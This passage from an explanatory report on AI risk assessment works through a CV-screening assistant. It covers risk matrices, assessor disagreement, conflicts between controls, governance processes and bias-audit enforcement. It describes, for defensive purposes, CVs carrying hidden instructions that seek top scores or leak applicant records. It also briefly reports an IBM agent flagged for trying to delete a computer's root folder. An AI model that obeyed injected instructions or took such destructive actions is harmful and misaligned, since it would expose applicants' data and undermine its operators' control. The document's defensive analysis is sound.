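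Lee and colleagues recruited through their own networks and chose people who had already taken part in privacy discussions, so ordinary teams may know less about privacy. The numbers are counts of people who raised a subject in conversation, not estimates of how common a view is across the industry.

Several of the same researchers then built a tool for people without privacy training. In *Privy*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 24 practitioners to assess either a meeting assistant or a social media feature. Half used a worksheet containing the 12 risks from the 2023 taxonomy. The other half worked with a version that used the language model GPT-4.1 to suggest uses and risks and to generate questions about possible remedies. Each person chose three risks in 25 minutes and planned remedies in another 15. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the results from 1 to 6 without knowing which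 version had produced them.

| Experts' average rating | With the language model | With the worksheet |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is relevant to the product | 5.09 | 4.06 |
| The risk could have a significant impact | 5.46 | 4.49 |
| The plan addresses the risk | 4.37 | 3.35 |
| The plan is practical | 4.42 | 3.42 |

The language model clearly improved the assessments, but participants often copied its suggestions, so the experts were partly grading GPT-4.1. The study also had no group that worked without either version of the tool. Because everyone chose just three risks, the study cannot show whether the tool helps people find all the important ones.

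Participants were poor judges of their own work. They considered their remedies effective for 78% of the risks, while the experts' average rating was 3.86, just below "slightly agree". The two versions scored almost the same for usability (76.0 and 75.6 out of 100), although one produced much better assessments. An employer therefore cannot rely on a team's satisfaction with its privacy tool and should have an expert review the result. One participant worried that less experienced colleagues would accept whatever the model proposed, which is another reason for a team to make its own list first.

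### Whether compliance checks replace the search for harm

Critics argue that compliance work gives teams a reason to stop looking for privacy risks. Six people in Lee and colleagues' 2024 interviews described this effect. When a lead designer raised users' concerns, colleagues replied that the product already met the requirements. *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work* (Hahn and Alva, 2026) adds a problem specific to AI. Traditional compliance compares a company's practices with its published policies on collecting, using, disclosing and keeping data, but an AI system may itself determine what data it needs, take more than the task requires and move it to another context before the user notices. Hahn and Alva still think ordinary privacy law should apply to AI, but they want companies to build the law's principles into the system's design.

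A company can also complete every form correctly while its system behaves differently from what the forms describe. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) gives the example of an opt-out setting that is not applied to a later training job. It also cites surveys in which 42% to 52% of companies that test AI before release had shipped a feature that passed testing and later failed. The surveys covered failures of every kind, so they do not show how often privacy checks miss something.

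Defenders of compliance can reply that many teams would do no privacy work without it. The GDPR's impact assessment, for instance, requires a description of how the organisation processes the data, and a team can hardly write one without tracing where the data goes. The product director of the job-matching tool lacked this overview. For the screening assistant, tracing the data would show that CVs leave the employer's computers.

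The reply is convincing only if the map is accurate, and a map that staff draw from policies and contracts will show only the intended data flows. The employer can check the map by uploading 20 invented CVs with unique names, opting them out of training and later requesting their deletion. After the deletion deadline, the employer searches the database, the saved notes and the recruiters' mailboxes for those names, and the provider searches its logs, backups and training sets. Any name they find means that the map is missing a data flow or that the deletion was incomplete.

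## Scoring the risks and choosing what to do about them

The searches identified six specific risks, some supported by good figures and others by hardly any. The employer now has to decide which to deal with first and what to do about each. Many organisations start with a risk matrix, a grid that turns estimates of likelihood and severity into a single score.

### The five-by-five matrix

Assessors rate likelihood and severity in bands from 1 to 5, then multiply the two numbers. In *Risk matrix*, an example from New Zealand's transport agency (NZTA), scores run from 1 to 25, and an activity that scores 20 or more must not go ahead. An employer that counts only its own losses might define the bands like this.

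| Band | Chance in a year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1% | Below $10,000 |
| 2 | 1% to 10% | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| 3 | 10% to 50% | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 4 | 50% to 90% | $1 million to $10 million |
| 5 | Above 90% | Above $10 million |

The method is quick and needs no statistics, but the scores can mislead. Here are three risks on this scale.

| Risk | Bands | Score | Expected yearly loss |
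|---|---|---|---|
| 45% chance of losing $900,000 | 3 × 3 | 9 | $405,000 |
| 12% chance of losing $110,000 | 3 × 3 | 9 | $13,200 |
| 55% chance of losing $150,000 | 4 × 3 | 12 | $82,500 |

The first two risks tie, although one has an expected loss 31 times as large as the other. The third outranks the first, although its expected loss is only about a fifth as large. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that both faults occur in risk matrices generally. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

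A matrix can even do worse than chance when the likelier risks are the milder ones. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, count as "high" above 0.5 and "low" below it, and always add up to 0.75. A risk with likelihood 0.6 and severity 0.15 gets one "high" rating, so it ranks above a risk with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35, which gets none. But the first risk has an expected loss of 0.09 and the second 0.14. The same reversal occurs for every pair in which only one risk has a "high" rating, so tossing a coin would rank them better. The employer's list mixes frequent small losses with rare large ones, a pattern that the blog Eight to Late (2009) points out is common.

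Scores are also a poor guide to spending, because a manager whose target is to lower them may buy the control that saves less. Cutting the chance of the $900,000 loss from 45% to 12% saves $297,000 a year on average but leaves the score at 9, while a control that cuts the chance of a $150,000 loss from 51% to 49% saves $3,000 and lowers the score from 12 to 9.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains that band numbers only put things in order, like places in a race, so multiplying them has no defined meaning. He repeats an example from Cox about two fuel leaks, one that spills an ounce five times an hour and another that spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, the second leak gets the higher rating even though the first loses 52.5 pounds a week. The priority numbers in failure mode and effects analysis, including the 378 for the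 lost CV column, have the same defect.

Krisper would abandon matrices, while Cox recommends using them cautiously and explaining the judgements behind them. Cox's advice suits a small employer better, provided the employer writes the underlying estimates next to each score. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people, in which a matrix did not always convey risks better than plain text. When the bands grew by multiples, as the loss bands do here, people understood the matrix better if its labels showed that growth.

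### Putting different harms on one scale

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a single matrix can cover several kinds of loss if they can all be expressed in common terms, such as money. A lost interview or an exposed illness is hard to express that way. If only the employer's own costs counted, the guessed illness would score close to zero.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) rates ten kinds of harm on one scale. Its middle level, "substantial", includes losses of $1 million to $100 million, 1 to 99 casualties, widespread discrimination, and a breach of up to a million people's identifiable data. A leak of the employer's 10,000 records would get the same rating as an accident that kills several people, which few people would accept. The researchers acknowledge that the harms at each level may not be equivalent.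 They built the scale for risks to whole societies, so most of the employer's six risks would fall into the same two levels.

### How far assessors' scores differ

Two people may score the same risk differently even with a good scale. In *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) studied hazards in public leisure activities and found that assessors could give the same hazard vastly different ratings. The ratings remained scattered after long reflection, and Ball and Watt attribute this to the assessors' different beliefs and views of the world.

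Assessors also disagree with themselves. Carvalho and Melo, in *Semi-quantitative Approach in Risk Assessment*, gave 44 analysts the same descriptions, pictures and videos of six risks in an airbag factory, and asked them to apply four scoring methods. In most cases agreement between analysts was low (under 0.6, where 1 is perfect). It was also mostly low between an analyst's first scores and those the same person gave five months later. More experienced analysts did not agree more. In a European airline, ten accident investigators who rated 12 real events reached only low to moderate agreement, according to *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*

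The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard method in security, grades software weaknesses from 0 to 10. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) had 196 CVSS users score common weaknesses. For one well-known flaw in websites, 58% thought that the victim had to do something for the attack to work, and the rest disagreed. Nine months later, 59 of the users scored the same weaknesses again, and 68% of them changed a severity rating. Years of experience made no difference to accuracy. Consulting the official documents helped, but 30% had never read them. One participant admitted to choosing an answer arbitrarily because it produced the low score that seemed right. CVSS measures only severity, so a score from the assistant's supplier doesn't indicate how likely an attack is.

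Experts can disagree most about the most serious topics. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) found that experts' ratings of AI responses about mental health differed more on suicide than on attention disorders, with average deviations of 0.60 and 0.46 points. None of these studies tested people filling in a risk register for an AI system. But airbag factories and software flaws are more familiar than hiring assistants, so there is little reason to expect better agreement when people score AI risks.

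In *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, a paper from the IASEAI conference on AI safety, Murphy and Matthews (2026) propose replacing some of this judgement with evidence. They point out that teams have an incentive to score their own risks low, because a high score can delay a release. Their method lists 64 observable factors, such as how sensitive the data is and whether anyone has tested for bias. As a rule of thumb, a rating starts at 1 and rises by one for each factor present. The guessed illness would score 4 for impact, because it involves very sensitive data, involves thousands of applicants and is hard to put right after a rejection.

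A reader can check those three facts, which is an advantage over a bare "4". The arithmetic is weaker. The factors all count equally, and any beyond the fourth change nothing. The paper then suggests this formula, with each part rated from 1 to 5:

risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5)

The lowest control rating still cuts the risk score by a fifth, and a rating of 5 cuts it to zero. If likelihood and impact are both 4, raising a control's rating from 3 to 4 halves the score from 6.4 to 3.2. A team can therefore get a low score just by rating its controls optimistically. Murphy and Matthews acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their method improves decisions. The employer can use the factors as a list of evidence to collect and leave out the formula.

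### Ranges, scenarios and limits

Assessors can estimate a range instead of choosing a band. The register's figure of one leak in ten years comes from five malicious CVs a year, each with a 2% chance of success. Suppose the employer is 90% sure that the number of CVs lies between 1 and 25, and the chance of success between 0.4% and 10%. Multiplying the extremes would give 0.004 to 2.5 leaks a year, but both values are unlikely to be at their extremes together. Monte Carlo simulation instead uses a computer to draw thousands of values from each range and multiply them in pairs.

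If the two estimates are independent and each is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by it (a lognormal distribution), 90% of the results lie between about 0.01 and 1 leak a year. That range covers three of the matrix's five likelihood bands. The register's "once in ten years" is the median. The average is 0.26 leaks a year, or one in about four years, because a few very high values raise it.

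Krisper recommends this approach, together with a loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance that losses will exceed each possible amount. Managers can compare the curve with the losses they are willing to accept. But the ranges are still guesses when data are scarce, and a smooth curve can make them look like measurements. Neither method helps with a risk or cause that nobody thought of, as Krisper concedes.

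Assessors can also spread their estimate over several scenarios. Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked their 272 experts to divide 100 points among five levels of severity for each risk. An assessor who puts all 100 points on level 3 has the same average as one who puts 50 on level 1 and 50 on level 5, but the first expects a manageable problem and the second sees an even chance of disaster. A single score would hide that difference. Using the Delphi method, the experts worked anonymously in three rounds and could revise their ratings after reading the others' reasons. This keeps people from simply agreeing with the most senior person.

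The results also show how uncertain such estimates are. Even with cost-effective precautions, the panel put the chance of a catastrophe within five years (for example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) at 5% or more for each of 24 kinds of AI risk. Saeri and colleagues warn that these figures are averages of beliefs, that the experts disagreed most about the extremes, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than successful forecasters do. The ranking also depended on the question. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th by severity but eighth when the experts named their three main concerns, partly because only specialists in each risk rated its severity, while everyone answered the question about concerns.

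A small version is enough for the employer. A recruiter, an engineer from the provider and a privacy officer can each score the list of risks alone, explain their scores to each other and then score it again. The register should include the spread of their final scores, because people can agree after discussion and still be wrong.

All these methods allow a large benefit or a low probability to outweigh a harm, which a rights-based limit does not. For example, the employer might decide that the assistant must not reject people because of their sex or a disability, however much time the assistant saves and however few people it would reject for those reasons. The employer applies such a limit before any scoring, and has to change or stop using a system that breaks it.

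Someone still has to define a breach. A limit of zero wrongful rejections would rule out human recruiters too, while a minimum selection-rate ratio of 0.80 would count 0.79 as a breach and 0.81 as acceptable. For a group of 50 applicants, the data cannot show whether the assistant is above or below 0.80. In that case, the employer can set the limit on causes of bias that it can test. For example, it can require that two CVs that differ only in a career gap get the same score unless the job requires unbroken experience.

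### Matching controls to risks

The four possible responses to a risk are to avoid, reduce, transfer or accept it. Avoiding it means removing the function or data that creates it, which makes sense when the assistant can do its job without them. Reducing it is better when the employer needs the function. A contract can transfer the cost to the provider, but not the harm. If the employer accepts a risk, it should record a manager's name, a reason and a review date, so that others can tell the risk was accepted and not forgotten.

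Most of the work is finding controls that reduce a risk. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 such controls from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025, and sorted them into four categories with 23 subcategories.

| Category | Controls | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 248 (30%) | Risk management (125) |
| Technical and security | 101 (12%) | Model safety engineering (38) |
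| Operational process | 295 (36%) | Testing and auditing (127) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 (21%) | Risk disclosure (44) |

The other 16 did not fit, among them "avoiding hype". Testing and risk management together account for 30% of the collection, but a test protects people only if someone acts on the result. An employer that chose its controls in these proportions would produce many reports but have few barriers against harm. The counts reflect how often the documents mention a control, and two documents, from NIST and the British government, supplied 45% of the total.

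The collection is also hard to search by risk. Seven of the 13 documents link controls to risks explicitly, two link them only implicitly, and four do not link them at all. Most concern developers of the most capable models, not companies that buy a finished product. The researchers did not assess how well the controls work, what they cost or how they affect one another.

The employer can still use the subcategories by asking, for each row of the register, which of them would remove the cause, interrupt the event or limit the harm. The examples in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, the public version of the collection, suggest several controls for the assistant.

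| Subcategory | Published example | Use in the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Staged deployment | Treating model updates as new deployments | Repeat the career-gap test before each update goes live (removes a cause) |
| Model safety engineering | Restricting capabilities | Let the assistant open only the current applicant's records (interrupts the event) |
| Data governance | Privacy controls for user data | Keep CVs out of the provider's training data (removes the cause) |
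| User rights and recourse | Appeals and explanations | Let applicants see and correct the text taken from their CV (limits the harm) |

The last of these is cheap and would catch the lost column before the assistant scores anyone.

### When one control makes another risk worse

**Privacy and small groups.** Differential privacy hides each person's contribution by adding random noise, which reduces accuracy most for small groups. Suppose the employer publishes the number of people shortlisted from each group, with differential privacy at ε = 0.1. The typical error is about 14 people. That is about 1% of the 1,200 people shortlisted from group A, but more than twice the six shortlisted from the small ethnic group, so the published figure for the small group could not reveal discrimination. At ε = 1, which gives weaker privacy, the typical error falls to 1.4 people.

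Something similar can happen in training, where the cap on each example's influence affects unusual examples most. These examples are needed for a model to read unusual CVs correctly, so a provider that adds differential privacy should repeat its bias tests and report the results for each group.

To check for bias by comparing ethnic groups, or disabled and non-disabled applicants, the employer needs data that would do serious harm if it leaked. If the employer adds this data to the applicant database, the CV with hidden instructions could expose it too. It should keep the data in a separate store that the assistant cannot reach, with a code instead of each applicant's name.

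Deleting old applications limits what a leak can expose, but it also removes data needed to test for bias. A group of 50 applicants a year is too small to test without several years of data. The employer can delete the CVs and keep only each applicant's group, outcome and job type, and the model version. Even these records may identify someone, such as the only blind applicant for a finance post, so rare combinations need broader categories.

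**Security logs and personal data.** Investigators need logs to reconstruct an attack, but logs of what people send to a model gather personal data in one place. One anonymous expert in the 2026 survey by Saeri and colleagues expected frequent large leaks from such stores, and recommended turning off prompt logging by default and limiting how long companies keep data. But short limits make slow thefts harder to detect. If someone uploads two malicious CVs a week and the employer clears the log every 30 days, the log will hold only eight or nine traces of the attack, among more than 800 honest applications. A reasonable compromise is to delete the contents after 30 days and keep only the time of each search, the number of records it returned and a code for the upload that triggered it for a year.

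A filter that removes text a human reader cannot see protects against hidden instructions, but it can also hurt honest applicants. A scanned CV is often a picture with an invisible layer of text on top. The filter would delete that layer, which is all the assistant can read, and the applicant would get a low score for an empty document. The employer should test the filter on scanned CVs and send any CV that loses most of its text to a recruiter.

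### Scores and responses for the six risks

The employer can keep the likelihood bands from the first table and measure severity by the number of people harmed. Band 1 is an inconvenience, 2 is fewer than ten people harmed, 3 is 10 to 99, 4 is 100 to 999, and 5 is 1,000 or more. For harms that build up gradually, the count covers a whole year. A lost interview and a leaked address are equally bad on this scale, and the employer should record that judgement in the register.

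| Risk | Estimate before controls | Score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career gaps | Up to 200 people in group B lose a place each year; the cause is likely but unproven | 4 × 4 = 16 | Reduce; avoid if that fails |
| Misread CVs | About 40 qualified people lose a place each year | 5 × 3 = 15 | Reduce |
| Emailed records | About one leak a year, of up to 10,000 people's records | 4 × 5 = 20 | Avoid |
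| Inflated score | About eight honest applicants lose a place each year | 5 × 2 = 10 | Reduce; accept the rest |
| Guessed illness | Notes on 140 to 640 applicants a year | 5 × 4 = 20 | Avoid |
| CVs in training data | Up to 10,000 applicants and their referees; likelihood unknown | 5 to 25 | Avoid |

The figure for inflated scores assumes that one CV in 250 contains a request for a top score and that one in five of these requests works. Emailed records and guessed illness both have a risk score of 20, but emailed records could harm many times more people in a year, so the employer should not use risk scores alone to decide which risks to address first.

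The employer should start with the training data, where the score is least certain and asking the provider takes almost no effort. If the provider trains on customers' CVs, the employer should insist on a contract that forbids it, and look for another supplier if the provider refuses. A clause that makes the provider pay for a breach is also useful, but it doesn't replace these steps.

The guessed illness and the emailed records come next, because the assistant can do its job without the functions that cause them. Fixed fields for skills, qualifications and experience can replace the free-form notes, but the career-gap test still has to cover guesses that affect the score without appearing in the notes. Fixed email wording and access to only the current applicant's records prevent a bulk leak by email, and that protection is worth the small loss of convenience.

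The provider can repair the text extractor, and applicants can check the result. Career gaps are harder to address because the employer must first find out whether they explain the difference between the groups. Under the rights-based limit, if CVs that differ only in an irrelevant gap still get different scores after the provider's changes, the employer should stop using the scores for shortlisting, whatever the matrix shows.

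To catch inflated scores, recruiters can read each shortlisted CV before they see its score. They have to read these CVs before the interviews anyway, so most of the 147 hours this takes is existing work done in a different order. If they catch three in four of the false scores, about two honest applicants a year will still lose a place. The head of recruitment can accept this remaining risk in writing and review it after a year, or sooner if the number of CVs that contain a request for a top score rises.

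## How organisations carry out the work during development

Under the employer's plan for its six risks, the provider, a lawyer, the recruiters and a manager all have tasks. Larger organisations turn this into a fixed process, with a document from each step passed to the next person. The process below combines practices from companies and public bodies. In a small firm, one person may do several of the steps.

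| Step | Who does it | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | The business owner, here the head of recruitment | A form describing the purpose, data, supplier and people affected |
| Triage | A governance officer | A risk category, with the reason for it |
| Specialist review | A lawyer, a privacy officer and a security engineer | An impact assessment and rows in the risk register |
| Testing | Testers, with help from the provider | A test plan, results and a ticket for each failure |
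| Release decision | A senior manager outside recruitment | A signed decision with conditions and remaining risks |
| Monitoring | The business owner and the governance officer | Logs, periodic reports and incident records |

### From intake form to monitoring

The process starts when someone wants to buy, build or change an AI system. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) recommends that every significant system have a named business owner and a documented route to legal, compliance, technology and security staff. The organisation should also settle who approves a release and who decides whether specialists need to review the system. Otherwise the person who wants the system, such as a head of recruitment, may also decide whether anyone examines it.

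Triage sorts the forms by how much attention each system needs. The same framework has seven categories based on the EU AI Act, including "potentially prohibited", "potentially high-risk" and "apparently outside scope". Uncertain cases have their own category and go to a specialist, so the officer doesn't have to guess. The screening assistant falls into the "potentially high-risk" category.

US federal agencies use a simpler division. OMB, the White House budget office, requires minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. Some uses, such as medical devices and biometric identification, count as high-impact by default. Officials can decide that a system doesn't meet the definition, but they must track those decisions, according to the news site FedScoop. The test is whether the system's output is "the principal basis" for a decision, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption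 across the federal government* (2026). An employer that applied this test could argue that recruiters, not the assistant, choose whom to interview. But if recruiters open only the shortlist, the assistant's output determines the outcome of the other 8,200 applications.

Specialists then examine the systems that triage has selected. FedScoop reports that the US Department of Labor uses an Impact Assessment Form to record how a system meets the required practices, and that the Department of Energy has set up a working group on high-impact AI. At the employer, the privacy officer would trace the applicants' data and the security engineer would draw up the threat model. Ziosi and colleagues say that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so the engineer should not assume that the provider has considered the CV with hidden instructions.

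Testing also involves administration. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) includes a study of four practitioners. One manager is responsible for the rules for red teaming, regularly reviews whether her organisation's controls are current, and reports to its leadership. A compliance lead tracks test findings through a governance platform, tickets and quarterly reports. Another practitioner classifies the severity of reported failures. Saeri and colleagues found that documents use "red teaming" for different activities by different people, so the employer's test plan has to define its terms. It should state who will attack the assistant, what access they get and what counts as a success.

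An organisation that tests many systems can reuse much of this work. The auditing firm described by Galdon Clavell and colleagues reuses its definitions, measures and severity thresholds, and writes only the scope, results and findings anew for each audit. The thresholds depend on how a leak happens. A model gets the worst severity rating if it reveals personal data from its input in 60% of trials, but 30% is enough if the data comes from its training, because the people concerned do not know that the model holds it. The firm also leaves a visible blank where it has no test yet, for example for leaks from one customer to another. The employer should do the same, because its applicants' CVs could leak to another customer if the provider trains on them.

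The results go to a release gate, where a system must meet stated conditions before it can proceed. For an assistant that scores CVs, the conditions might be that CVs differing only in an irrelevant career gap get the same score, that 300 attempts to obtain another applicant's records all fail, and that the provider has agreed in writing not to train on CVs. The manager who approves the release should not be responsible for filling vacancies by a deadline.

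After release, the business owner monitors the shortlisting rates, complaints and logs. After each update from the provider, the assistant goes through the relevant tests and the gate again.

### What developers and risk staff report

Developers notice some risks more readily than others. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents. Nineteen mentioned inaccurate output, which becomes more serious when an agent bases each step on the last. Ten mentioned attacks on the tools and data connected to an agent, and eight mentioned agents breaking their own rules. In one case, a security team flagged an IT agent for trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains every other folder on a computer.

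The developers ranked risks to the agent's performance, its adoption by users and the client's needs above risks to society and to users' privacy. They hesitated over controls that would delay the product or reduce its value, and over work they considered someone else's job. A developer with these priorities would fix an assistant that sends invitations to the wrong people long before one that guesses at people's illnesses, because customers would complain about the invitations but might never notice the guesses.

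Many controls, such as requiring human approval or limiting access, also reduce the autonomy that makes an agent attractive. The developers had no reliable way to measure whether such controls worked. The provider of the screening assistant faces the same trade-off, because fixed email wording stops leaks but makes the product less flexible than a competitor's.

These 35 people may be more careful than most, since all had already worked on reducing the risks of agents, and IBM had an AI ethics board and governance software. Three of the researchers who coded the interviews worked for IBM, but researchers from outside the company helped develop the findings.

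A good process can also fail to influence the people who build the systems. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes an organisation whose governance team coached colleagues and clearly explained the goals of responsible AI (RAI). Developers still largely ignored the assessment templates, and one said she would use them only if she had to. When the researchers asked a data scientist about concerns, the data scientist immediately replied that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". The same answer on the employer's intake form could prevent any search for risks.

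In smaller companies the whole process may depend on one person. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a start-up where a governance officer had been working alone to translate legal requirements into technical language, in documents that others rarely read. A workshop made this work a shared concern, but seven of the eight participants agreed afterwards that governance competes with product quality for time and resources, and the officer remained responsible for compliance.

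Teams also struggle to involve outsiders. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on companies, reports that practitioners have no structured way to bring in users' views. All the healthcare studies it covers found that developers had difficulty sharing internal data with medical staff, who also had little time for repeated sessions. People who label training data could spot problems early but often lack the training to do so. An employer that wants to hear from former applicants should therefore make consulting them a required part of specialist review, with a date and a budget.

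### How much of the work gets done

Some of the clearest figures come from public bodies, because auditors can examine their work. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 17 assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure such as energy and water. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) checked them against six basic activities.

| Activity | Assessments that fully did it, out of 17 |
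|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 |
| Identify potential risks, including their likelihood and impact | 0 |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 |
| Identify ways to reduce risks | 16 |
| Link those measures to particular risks | 0 |

The agencies could list the uses of AI and the existing precautions, but could not identify which precaution mattered most. Only one assessment estimated how likely any of its risks were. This was partly because most agencies said they had followed a Department of Homeland Security template that did not cover likelihood. They also had only 90 days and were assessing whole industries, where likelihood is much harder to estimate than for a single AI system such as a hiring assistant.

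The department agreed to fix its guidance and expected to do so by 31 March 2025. GAO listed its recommendation as open, meaning it had not yet confirmed any action by the department. After returning to office in January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that required the assessments.

Seventy Dutch central government organisations told the Netherlands Court of Audit that they used or had used 433 AI systems. They had not weighed the benefits against the risks for more than half of these, according to the court's report *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024). For 35% of the systems in use, they did not know whether the system was meeting expectations.

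Of the 433 systems, 167 were experiments, and about two-thirds mainly supported internal work such as turning speech into text, so there were not necessarily hundreds of dangerous systems making decisions about citizens. But only 5% were in the public Algorithm Register, so outsiders could not check which of the others mattered. In August 2025 the Dutch cabinet acknowledged that registration was still insufficient, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025).

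US agencies reported over 3,600 uses of AI in 2025 and rated 445 of them, about 12%, as high-impact. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies may have carried out some tests without reporting them, so this figure measures documentation better than safety.

The agencies then had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the systems. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine required fields for its 90 high-impact uses in operation, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA had only one high-impact use and had not finished its independent review. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security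 were among those that had posted no update.

Some agencies met the requirement by reclassifying AI uses so that the safeguards no longer applied. The Department of Energy, for example, decided that two uses of Microsoft's Copilot tools were no longer high-impact. This may well have been right, since an office assistant doesn't necessarily make decisions about people. Brookings also matched entries from 2024 and 2025 and found 32 uses that had lost their high-risk status, including nine in law enforcement at the Department of Justice. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the system was not the principal basis for a decision.

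All these figures cover only the systems that organisations have listed. FedScoop reports that the US Small Business Administration published its first list in spring 2026, although it had used machine learning to look for loan fraud since at least 2021. According to City & State (2026), New York City relies on its agencies to report their own tools. A governance officer cannot triage an AI assistant that a department bought without filling in an intake form, so the organisation should also compare its intake forms with its software invoices.

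### Bias audits in New York City

New York's Local Law 144 requires private employers to publish their audits, which gives outsiders a rare chance to check them. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched for the required documents from 391 employers, five months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

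The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool, and others may have sent their notices by email. The law also covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides other conclusions. Employers judge this themselves, so two employers could use the same product and only one would have to audit it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell a violation from an exemption.

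Nearly all the published audits reported selection-rate ratios above 0.80. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had good reason not to publish, so the published ratios are a poor guide to hiring tools in general. If the screening assistant's audit gave a ratio of 0.70, for example, publishing it would give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination case. Not publishing could cost the employer at most $1,500 a day for a single violation, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more.

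Enforcement did little to change this calculation. The New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, reviewed the responsible city agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the agency checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The auditors also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% never reached the agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

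The city agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. But an agency that waits for complaints, and does not receive most of them, will have little evidence of whether violations are widespread. The city agency fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It declined to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to study why complaints are so rare.

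### Outside assessors inside AI companies

An auditor hired by an employer in New York usually cannot see the supplier's training data or how its model works. Developers of the most advanced models can give outsiders that access, and they have particular reason to because their written commitments to internal checks are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the safety frameworks of 12 developers. On risk governance, which includes who makes decisions, who may challenge them and who audits the work, the median score was 20%, with Anthropic highest at 49% and Cohere lowest at 7%. Seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit. A developer may do more than it has committed to in writing, but outsiders cannot hold it to practices it has not disclosed.

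Two developers have since let outside assessors work inside their companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company compares them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

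OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These limits matter most when the findings are bad. A report published after a model's release cannot help customers decide whether to adopt the model at launch. Readers of a redacted report also need to know what kind of material is missing, or they cannot tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing test result. The comparison with banks also makes these arrangements look stronger than they are, since bank examiners work for a regulator that can order changes. The arrangements are too new to judge by results. They could help the screening assistant's provider if it builds on one of these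 models, but METR will not test how the employer has connected the assistant to its email.

### Why practice is thin

Staff often blame a lack of time. The US agencies said that 90 days was too short, and IBM's developers put off controls that conflicted with their schedules. But federal agencies had a year's notice of the April 2026 deadline and had been working on similar safeguards since March 2024, according to FedScoop, and several were still late. Extending a deadline therefore helps only if someone is required to use the extra time for this work.

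Weak authority seems to explain more. Developers ignored optional templates even with good coaching, while Veterans Affairs completed its records when it would otherwise have had to shut systems down. These are very different organisations, and other agencies missed the same deadline, so the comparison is only suggestive. Authority also creates a new problem, because people have a reason to avoid a high-risk label once it brings extra work. The Netherlands Court of Audit identified this incentive in the Dutch system. The person who assigns the label should therefore not benefit from choosing a lower-risk one.

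Dependence on suppliers is a serious obstacle for organisations that buy their AI. Contractors were involved in 72% of the operational US federal AI uses for which Brookings had this information. ExecutiveGov reports that officials told GAO they had too few technical experts to evaluate suppliers' proposals and the performance of AI systems. The employer has the same difficulty finding out whether its provider trains on CVs. But supplier dependence cannot be the whole explanation, because IBM's developers built their own agents and still could not measure whether their controls worked.

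The evidence on late involvement is more indirect, though the mechanism is easy to see. A privacy officer who joins at intake can ask for fixed fields before the employer signs the contract, whereas one who joins a week before release has to ask the provider to rebuild a feature that recruiters have already seen and liked. The employer can avoid this by making the purchase depend on triage and by letting the governance officer stop a release without the head of recruitment's consent.

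### What light triage saves

Without a one-page triage form, specialists would spend most of their time on harmless systems. The Dutch auditors' vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, said that many systems used for internal operations carry few risks and already make government more efficient.

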